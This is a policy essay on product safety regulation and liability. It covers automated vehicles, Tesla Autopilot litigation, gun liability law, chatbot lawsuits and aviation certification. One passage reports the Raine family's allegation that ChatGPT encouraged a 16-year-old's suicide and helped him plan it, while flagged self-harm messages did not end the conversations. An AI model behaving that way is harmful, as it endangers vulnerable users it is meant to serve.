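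Automatic emergency braking has since provided another test of Mashaw and Harfst's account, and events have gone much as it would predict. In 2024 NHTSA required new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour, well beyond what many existing systems could do. The carmakers' trade association sued in January 2025. The agency has since announced, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, that it was moving to give carmakers two more years to comply.

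### Automated vehicles

Under the division of labour from 1966, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. Automated driving upsets this division because the software is part of the vehicle and also does the driving. It also moves part of development onto public roads, where a company's experiments can hurt people who never agreed to take part.

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, partly because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever the car drove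 itself, and relied on a safety operator, who was looking at her phone. The board mainly blamed the operator, but also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

No federal standard covered the software that Uber had added. A rule on testing might have covered it. California had a development-based rule of this kind, which required a permit to test automated cars on public roads. Uber began testing in San Francisco without a permit in December 2016, and moved its cars to Arizona after California revoked their registrations.

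Federal oversight of automated vehicle testing now rests largely on crash reports. NHTSA first ordered companies to file them in 2021, and the version in force, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), explicitly covers prototypes. A company must report a crash within five days if its automated system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, and if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag went off, or a pedestrian or cyclist was hit. For fully automated systems, the five-day deadline also applies when a vehicle had to be towed away, and companies must report many lesser crashes monthly. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation. The order doesn't require companies to get permission to test, but it gives the regulator information about the technology while it is still in development.

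These reports can lead to recalls. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes a 2026 case in which NHTSA identified 16 crashes of Avride test cars that had a safety monitor at the wheel. Some of the cars had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles. NHTSA opened an investigation in May, and Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August.

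As of early December 2026, no federal standard tests how well an automated car drives. NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" and ways to measure them, and its head, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Existing standards are written for cars with human drivers, so they require equipment such as a brake pedal and mirrors, which a driverless car doesn't need. NHTSA proposed dropping the pedal requirement for driverless cars in June 2026.

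Two companies dealt with the old standards in opposite ways. Amazon-owned Zoox asked for an exemption, and in July 2026 NHTSA allowed it to deploy up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels over two years. Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could charge for rides, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Tesla instead certified its own Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and began commercial service in Austin on September 3. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit will consider how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to the car.

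Self-certification is the normal American procedure, and the dispute over Tesla's Cybercab is about whether it covers a car without the controls that the standards specify (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Under type approval, an authority would have had to settle that question before the car carried any passengers. Instead, the service expanded to Dallas in November while the audit was still open. Morrison has said that the final rule for cars without manual controls will come soon, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确*).

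In *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2026), Aleksandar Bauranov makes a different criticism, arguing that each robotaxi company learns only from its own crashes. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, failed to detect her underneath and dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise left the dragging out of a crash report, lost its operating permit and eventually closed. Eight months later a car run by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, hit a metal barrier, kept moving with the barrier attached and scraped five parked cars.

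A recall doesn't address this kind of problem, because it covers vehicles that share a defect, and Waymo's cars didn't run Cruise's software. Bauranov wants Congress to let NHTSA issue directives to every operator. When one company's cars behaved dangerously, all the others would have to test for the same behaviour, correct it and prove by a deadline that they had done so. He also proposes common categories for incidents, independent public analysis of serious ones, and reports of near misses.

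In 2026, NHTSA declined to require near-miss reports because they would add to companies' reporting burden (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). That burden is real, but crash reports alone offer few lessons. Bauranov reports two deaths in 200 million miles for Waymo, about what the average American rate would imply, so deaths are still too few to reveal much. The reporting order also lets companies ask NHTSA to keep their written account of a crash confidential, and competitors could learn more from that account than from the rest of the report.

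The regulator does sometimes address the whole industry. In July 2026, Morrison told all self-driving companies to fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). But this was a demand followed by meetings, whereas Bauranov's directives would be binding.

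He models his proposal on the airworthiness directive, which the US aviation regulator uses to order repairs to aircraft already in service. The comparison is looser than he suggests, because a directive normally applies to one design of aircraft or engine and binds every airline that flies it, whereas robotaxi companies mostly run their own designs. An exact copy would therefore cover little more than a recall does now. To bind companies with unrelated software, NHTSA would have to define a dangerous behaviour precisely enough to test for it in any car, and its planned driving tests could provide some of those definitions.

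## Who is responsible when a product is used in ways its maker did not intend?

In the 1960s, American courts disagreed about whether a car's "intended use" included crashes. Carmakers accepted a duty to make cars reasonably safe for their intended use, but people don't buy cars to crash them. If intended use excluded crashes, a carmaker was not liable when a dangerous design injured someone in a crash, even if it knew that such crashes happened every day.

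### Is a crash part of a car's intended use?

Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car struck its left side, which collapsed and killed him. GM had built the car on an X-shaped frame without side rails. Evans's widow sued, claiming that side rails would have protected him better, though not that the frame had caused the collision. In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the dismissal of her lawsuit. The majority held that a car's intended purpose does not include collisions, even if the maker can foresee them. It reasoned that GM also knew people sometimes drive cars into water, but nobody suggested that it had to fit pontoons. The majority left legislators to decide whether carmakers should have to build cars that are safer in a crash.

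The Seventh Circuit soon followed its decision in *Evans* when, in *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation*, it rejected a claim that GM had been negligent in designing a car that could go so fast. The judges added that GM did not have to hide the car's power in its advertising in case "a wantonly negligent driver" misused it.

In 1968, another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, took the opposite view of crashes in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*. Erling Larsen had been driving a Chevrolet Corvair, the model Ralph Nader singled out in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, when a head-on collision drove the steering column back into his head. He argued that the solid steering shaft began so near the front of the car that it took the first force of the impact and acted like a spear. GM replied that it had no duty to make a car safer to crash in, and the trial court agreed. The Eighth Circuit reversed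 the decision and sent the case back. It had to assume for the appeal that Larsen's account of the design was true, so it did not find that GM had been negligent.

The judges accepted that a maker must provide for a product's intended use, but they read "intended use" more broadly. People use cars on crowded roads at high speed, and collisions there are "statistically inevitable". The court cited estimates that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. A maker that knows this must take reasonable care to limit the injuries.

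The duty does not require a car to be accident-proof or, as the court remarked in an apparent reply to *Evans*, to float on water. What counts as reasonable care depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, compared with the burden of preventing it. Collisions are common and a safer steering column need not make a car less useful, whereas cars rarely end up in lakes and pontoons would make them impractical for ordinary driving. The maker also pays only for the extra injury that its design caused. If the collision alone would have broken a driver's arm, and a badly placed steering column also fractured his skull, the maker owes damages only for the skull fracture.

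GM argued that the new federal vehicle Act should govern such matters instead. But Congress had specified in the Act that meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law, which judges develop through their decisions. American carmakers therefore face both product rules and liability for design, the combination that is generally best in Shavell's model.

The Seventh Circuit overruled *Evans* eleven years after deciding it, in *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1977). Jessee Huff was driving a truck near Terre Haute, Indiana, in 1970 when it jackknifed and hit a bridge support. The fuel tank burst, and he died of his burns. The court found no significant difference between his case and *Evans*, so following its precedent would have meant rejecting the claim. By then, most courts that had followed *Evans* had abandoned it, and Indiana, whose law governed the case,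 had adopted strict liability for defective products.

### Autopilot and the inattentive driver

A driver can misuse a car's software as well as its engine. Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps its distance from other traffic with steering that keeps the car in its lane, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the basic steering feature as intended for controlled-access highways, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

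NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because, for example, there was too little data, the other vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The remaining 467 fell into three groups.

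| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | None recorded |
| The driver switched off the automatic steering by accident and the car left the road | 111 | None recorded |

The crash analysis in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) supports the view that the drivers were at fault. Investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. A car at 60 miles per hour covers 440 feet in that time, which is normally more than enough room to stop. But in the crashes where records showed how the driver reacted, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

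NHTSA nevertheless concluded that the design was defective. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were paying attention, so the requirements were too weak. For years Tesla measured attention by the force of a driver's hands on the steering wheel, and Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes how owners wedged an orange or a water bottle in the wheel to imitate that force.

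Other features of Autopilot made inattention more likely. When a driver adjusted the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which could discourage people from taking part in the driving. Rival systems paused and then resumed. Autopilot's name also suggested that the car could drive itself, while rivals used words like "assist". NHTSA found that Tesla was unusual in its industry for combining a system that did so much of the driving with such weak checks on the driver. It found that this led to foreseeable misuse, which played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

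The investigation did not establish how often cars crash with Autopilot on. Tesla mostly receives data about crashes that set off an air bag or a similar device, and air bags go off in only 18% of crashes recorded by police. NHTSA based its finding on how the crashes happened, which is good evidence that better checks would have prevented some of them but does not show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall.

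In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had built with the steering feature for the American market, though it said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The recall's official title is "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". New software made the alerts more prominent, checked drivers more closely near traffic lights and stop signs and just after they turned on Autopilot, and suspended the feature for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings.

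NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and on the same day opened another, which it described in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars with the new software, and they fell into the same three groups. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, sets out more specific doubts. Tesla had added a setting meant to stop drivers from thinking the car was still steering when it wasn't. But on cars already sold, the owner had to find this setting in a menu and turn it on, and could turn it off again while driving. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began between the old software and the new. Tesla had also issued separate updates for problems such as skidding on wet roads, and NHTSA asked why these were not part of the recall.

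By the end of 2025, about 99% of the recalled cars had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This high rate shows the advantage of repairing cars by software update, but not that the repair works. The 20 crashes don't show whether it works either, because their number is hard to interpret without knowing how far the updated cars had travelled.

### The Benavides verdict

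A jury has also considered Autopilot's design. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her friend Dillon Angulo.

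McGee was plainly careless. He was using Autopilot on a road where Tesla had told drivers not to use it, and he was pressing the accelerator. But as Marquette Law School explains, the car had a record of his behaviour. Autopilot had shut off 23 times in three months because he ignored its warnings, including once during that drive. Each time, he could turn it back on by shifting into park and then back into drive.

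In June 2025 the judge let a jury consider two alleged design defects: that Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for, and that it did too little to keep drivers attentive. In August the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla says a pretrial agreement limits the total to $172 million, but the plaintiffs read it differently, according to Michigan Public (2025).

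Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that it mattered that the victims were bystanders. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing. The verdict therefore gives Tesla more reason to fear harming bystanders than its own customers.

In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and Tesla appealed. The appeal was still pending in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Also in July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M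 Autopilot crash verdict*.

Business groups made a fuller case for Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The plaintiffs had said the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera and braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. The brief argues that these features were not customary in 2019, that buyers did not expect them and that some had risks. For example, a car that brakes for objects beside the road may also brake when nothing is there and be hit from behind. Companies may also stop adding safety features if juries punish them for adding one without adding three more.

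The point about braking is a good one, and Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the maker built the product. But one of Florida's two tests for a defect is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Industry custom does not settle that, because a feature can be feasible before it is customary. Since 2017, GM had been selling a Cadillac with a hands-free system that used a camera to watch the driver and worked only on mapped highways. Tesla may have a better argument about causation, because McGee was controlling the speed himself and might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot.

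### Drawing the line at crime

McGee did not mean to hurt anyone, and American law treats deliberate harm very differently, at least when the product is a gun. The 2005 Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) bars most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over criminal misuse of their products. It keeps a version of the foreseeability test for accidents, so someone can still sue if a defect makes a gun fire when dropped. But when a person commits a crime by deliberately firing a gun, the Act treats that act as the only legal cause of any injury, even if the gun's design was defective.

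One of the Act's exceptions covers companies that cause harm by knowingly breaking a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of victims of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting used this exception to sue Remington over its advertising, and the company's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. Mexico tried to use it too, alleging that American gun makers had helped dealers supply its drug cartels. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that claim because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers aided illegal sales.

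Supporters of drawing the line at crime argue that a criminal makes a free choice, and that blaming the maker takes some of the responsibility away from the person who deserves it. Makers also often cannot prevent crime by changing the design. A stronger steering column protects a careless driver without making the car worse for anyone else, but a rifle that works for a hunter will also work for a murderer. If the maker had to pay for the murders, it would pass the cost on to hunters or leave the business. Congress also worried that lawsuits would let judges impose gun restrictions that legislatures had refused to pass.

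These arguments are strongest where the maker can do little, and weaker where a cheap precaution, such as a lock that only the owner can open, would prevent many crimes. Crimes can be as foreseeable as crashes, and criminals can seldom pay for the harm they do, so Shavell's theory gives some reason to put pressure on others who could prevent it. PLCAA goes further than these arguments require. Without the Act, a court could consider both the criminal's choice and the cost of a safer design, but the Act ends most cases before a court can do so. It covers only guns and ammunition, so it does not protect the makers of other products, such as cars or software.

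### Foreseeable misuse of software

The phone app Snapchat once offered a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. A Georgia couple sued Snap, the app's maker, alleging that a teenager drove at over 100 miles per hour to record her speed and crashed into their car. Snap cited *Schemel* in its defence. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), Georgia's Supreme Court noted that the Seventh Circuit had overruled *Schemel* to the extent that it relied on *Evans*. The court let the claim proceed, holding that a maker's duty to design with reasonable care covers foreseeable risks and has no general exception for intentional misuse by other people.

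The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems it classes as high-risk to assess the dangers of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of intended use. It defines such misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The Act determines a system's intended purpose partly from the company's advertising, so a company can't promote a product for one purpose and then rely on small print that forbids it.

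The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers compensation for harm caused by defective products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. When deciding whether a product was defective, a court must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's preamble extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children.

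Under the directive, a crime by someone else does not automatically end a maker's responsibility. If a hacker exploits a security flaw that made the product defective, the maker still owes the victim full compensation. Under PLCAA, the shooter alone would be responsible for a comparable crime with a defective gun. Holding the maker responsible is easier to defend for software, because a maker can often fix a security flaw without making the product less useful to honest customers.

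In American lawsuits over chatbots, courts first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in 2024. He had become deeply attached to one of its characters. The company argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred the suit. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not about the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle this case and several others, so no jury considered whether the design was defective.

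OpenAI has relied more directly on misuse as a defense. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company in California that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. In its November reply, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product. It said that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

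Under the reasoning in *Larsen*, a term that forbids a use is a weak defence by itself, because a company usually forbids what it expects some people to do. Tesla instructed McGee not to use Autopilot on that road, and the jury still held the company partly responsible. The repeated referrals to help are a better defence because they are evidence of care. However, the family alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm but did not end the conversations. If so, the case resembles McGee's 23 shut-offs, where the product detected the misuse but did little to stop it.

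## How does aviation regulate designers, airlines and pilots together?

For more than twenty years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903, Americans could build and fly aircraft without a federal inspection or licence. Many early pilots were barnstormers, who performed stunts at county fairs. In 1923 they had 179 accidents, which killed 85 people, according to Bauranov's essay in Issues in Science and Technology. Barnstormers opposed federal licensing because they feared it would put them out of work. Aircraft makers asked for licensing because few people would buy tickets for travel they associated with death.

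The U.S. Congress gave the makers what they wanted in the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which told the Secretary of Commerce to rate aircraft for airworthiness, examine pilots and mechanics, and write traffic rules to prevent collisions. Before registering an aircraft, the Secretary could demand full details of its design, calculations, materials and construction methods. Aviation law therefore combined product rules with use-based rules from the start, forty years before federal law did so for cars. The Act also gave the industry practical help by providing for government beacons, airways and weather reports.

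The Act applied to aircraft makers only when an aircraft flew, because its main offences were flying without the required certificates and breaking the traffic rules. Each carried a $500 penalty. Even then, an inventor who tested an unregistered prototype within one state did not need a federal aircraft certificate.

The first regulations came out on December 31, 1926. According to *William P. MacCracken, Jr.*, a history by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), today's US aviation regulator, the first type certificate went to the Buhl Airster, a three-seat biplane. MacCracken, who had helped write the Act and ran the office that enforced it, received the first federal pilot's licence. He had offered the licence to Orville Wright, who declined because he no longer flew.

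Crashes prompted many of the later changes. The Commerce Department began publishing its accident reports after a 1931 crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne. In 1935 another crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department's investigators blamed the airline and its crew, but a Senate committee blamed the department itself, which ran the radio beacons that guided pilots. In 1938 Congress created a separate board to investigate accidents.

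On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided at 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both crews were flying under visual rules, so they were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* describes the collision as a major factor in the creation of the Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was first called. But Congress took two years to act. A presidential adviser recommended an independent aviation agency in May 1957. According to *Air Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, Congress moved faster only after two collisions between military and civilian aircraft in the spring of 1958. The *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* put one agency in charge of airspace for both civil and military aircraft.

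### The permissions behind one airliner

Federal law still regulates design and operation together. A single section of the U.S. Code's *Safety Regulation* (2011) requires the FAA to set standards for the design and construction of aircraft, their maintenance, their reserve fuel and their crews' working hours. An airliner needs several permissions, held by different people, before it can carry passengers.

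A company developing a new airliner can run computer models, test parts in a wind tunnel and start a prototype's engines on the ground without an FAA certificate. To fly the prototype, it needs an experimental certificate. eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* covers flights to test new design concepts and flights to show that a design complies with the regulations. These certificates last up to three years, limit where the aircraft can fly and whom it can carry, and don't allow the company to sell tickets. This is a development-based rule that protects people on the ground and in other aircraft, much as California's permit for testing automated cars protects other road users.

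The type certificate approves the design. It is a product rule, but the FAA gets involved long before the product is finished, according to its guide *How it Works* (2026). The company briefs the agency on the proposed aircraft, and the two settle the "certification basis", the rules that the design must meet. If a feature is too new for the existing rules, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The company then proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA reviews those plans. Inspectors check that the prototype matches the drawings, and the FAA authorises and oversees the official flight tests. A new type usually takes five to nine years to certify. The company may change or abandon the design at any point, but it has good reason to consult the regulator before making expensive choices.

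A factory can build a good design badly, so the FAA audits a company's quality system before granting it a production certificate, which allows it to manufacture copies of the approved design. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts that the design required.

Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a company with a production certificate can get an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds without further proof.

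An airline that buys the aircraft also needs an operating certificate, which it obtains through a five-phase process. According to the FAA's *Completing the Certification Process*, later steps include tabletop emergency exercises, an evacuation demonstration and proving flights, all before the airline carries paying passengers. The pilots need licences too, including a type rating for the kind of airliner they fly.

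| Permission | Who holds it | What it controls | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental certificate | Usually the maker | Test flights of a prototype | Development-based |
| Type certificate | The maker | The design | Product |
| Production certificate | The maker | How the factory builds copies | Development-based |
| Airworthiness certificate | The aircraft's owner | The condition of one aircraft | Product |
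| Airline operating certificate | The airline | Training, maintenance and operations | Use-based |
| Crew licences | Each pilot | Skill, knowledge and health | Use-based |

The production certificate counts as development-based here because it governs how a company builds aircraft before delivery, but it does not restrict research into new designs. The airworthiness certificate is partly use-based because it remains valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft.

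### How accidents become rules

The Cutting crash had shown the problem with letting a regulator investigate accidents it might have helped cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took over civil aviation investigations in 1967 and became fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. It can criticise the FAA freely, but the FAA decides whether to adopt its recommendations.

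Investigators also want to hear about mistakes that didn't end in a crash. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake, and their company had warned only its own pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, set up in 1976, lets pilots and air traffic controllers report such mistakes in confidence. NASA runs it and removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally doesn't punish pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

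The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order, to address an unsafe condition. Bauranov wants to adapt these directives for robotaxis. Other countries' regulators issue similar orders and normally follow the lead of the country that approved the design.

The loss of Air France 447 shows how these parts work together. On June 1, 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The ice soon cleared, but one pilot had pulled the nose up too far. The wings stalled, meaning they lost much of their lift, and the crew held the aircraft in the stall until it hit the Atlantic. All 228 people on board died. According to Bauranov, the two-year search for the wreck cost about $40 million.

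The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 involved both a problem with the product, its airspeed sensors, and a problem with its use, the crew's response when the sensors failed. Within months, European regulators ordered airlines to replace the suspect sensors on A330s and the related A340s. Airlines around the world later had to train pilots to recover from stalls at high altitude. Investigators from France, which had approved the aircraft, worked with authorities in Brazil, where the flight began.

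Bauranov credits the Air France 447 crash with reshaping training at hundreds of airlines. In the United States, much of that change was already under way. According to the U.S. Code, Congress ordered rules on stall training in August 2010, nine months before searchers recovered the plane's flight recorders. It did so mainly in response to a crash near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, in which the captain had also pulled the nose up in a stall. US airlines had until March 2019 to provide the new training. Before the Air France crash, crews had already reported similar failures of speed sensors, and the airline had only just begun to replace them.

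### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had approved the design only in March 2017, so suspicion fell on the agency's approval as well as on Boeing.

The MAX was a new version of an airliner from the 1960s. Boeing had given it larger engines and mounted them further forward and higher, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) corrected this by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wings met the air, although the aircraft had two. In both crashes the sensor in use gave a false reading, and MCAS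 kept forcing the nose down.

Design rules require a system to be more reliable if its failure would be more dangerous. The scale Boeing used allowed a failure with "major" effects at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one at most once in a billion. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major because it assumed the pilots would notice and correct it.

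That rating made a great difference to the design. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. A system that depends on it alone could just meet the limit for a major failure but would miss the limit for a catastrophic one by a factor of 10,000. If the system acted only when two sensors agreed, and they failed independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour would be

10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10,

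or one in ten billion, which is within the catastrophic limit. Had Boeing assumed that ordinary pilots might not cope, the rules would have pushed it towards a design that used both sensors.

Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by making the nose drop, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. In the real emergencies, crews also faced a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings at the same time. Boeing had earlier evidence that the assumption was doubtful. According to a House committee's 2020 report, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the result catastrophic.

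The crews also lacked information, because Boeing had asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had made the software much more powerful. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots of the previous 737 needed simulator time to switch to the MAX.

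Boeing employees did much of the review work on the FAA's behalf. Federal law lets the agency delegate checks to qualified people at a manufacturer, and the 1926 Act already allowed the government to accept reports from makers' employees. In *Airworthiness Certification*, written after the crashes, the FAA says that it has never let companies certify their own aircraft, that it spent about five years on the MAX, and that its own experts tested MCAS in flight. But a flight test of working software reveals little about what a surprised crew will do when a sensor fails. The FAA had delegated approval of the MCAS safety assessment to Boeing, so nobody outside the company closely examined the assumption behind it.

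Shavell points out that companies usually know more than officials about their own work, which is a good argument for delegation. The argument is much weaker when the question is how ordinary pilots behave, because Boeing's engineers had no special knowledge of that and Boeing had a large financial interest in the answer.

The FAA first responded to the Lion Air crash with an emergency directive on how pilots should handle the failure, which regulated the use of the aircraft but left the defect in place. That December, the agency estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The Ethiopian crew followed part of the procedure and cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, but they were then flying too fast to turn the tail back by hand. China and then many other countries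 grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on March 13, 2019.

The Boeing 737 MAX returned to service in the United States after November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time it detects a steep angle, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Pilots have to train for it in a simulator.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, but with restrictions. The FAA may not delegate its review of a critical design feature's safety assessment until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command, and the FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who work on its behalf.

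The Act also barred the FAA from approving any new airliner after 2022 unless it had a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so Congress exempted them and instead required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the night of January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. Investigators put most of the blame on how the FAA had organised the airspace.

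The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes how the risk built up. As the jet prepared to land, the tower controller asked its crew to switch to a runway whose approach path crossed a helicopter route. The controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes during a busy period. The helicopter's instructor twice said he could see the jet, though he was probably looking at another aircraft, and asked for "visual separation", which made the helicopter crew responsible for avoiding the jet. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words.

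Helicopters on the route had to stay at or below 200 feet. The FAA's rule in the Federal Register (2026) cites an NTSB finding that a helicopter at that height over the eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. The gap was smaller further out over the river. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter was too high partly because the Army had not made sure its pilots understood how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

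In a little over three years, monitoring data had recorded 85 events in which aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Air traffic staff had also raised concerns. The NTSB found that the FAA neither acted on this evidence nor regularly reviewed the route as its own rules required. Its statement of probable cause listed these failures first, along with the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots seeing each other, the method that had failed over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

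The FAA regulates the industry and also runs air traffic control, so in this case the regulator was also an operator. Near-miss reports are little use if the organisation receiving them doesn't have to act on them. The NTSB could say so publicly because it is independent of the FAA, but it had no power to move the route before anyone died.

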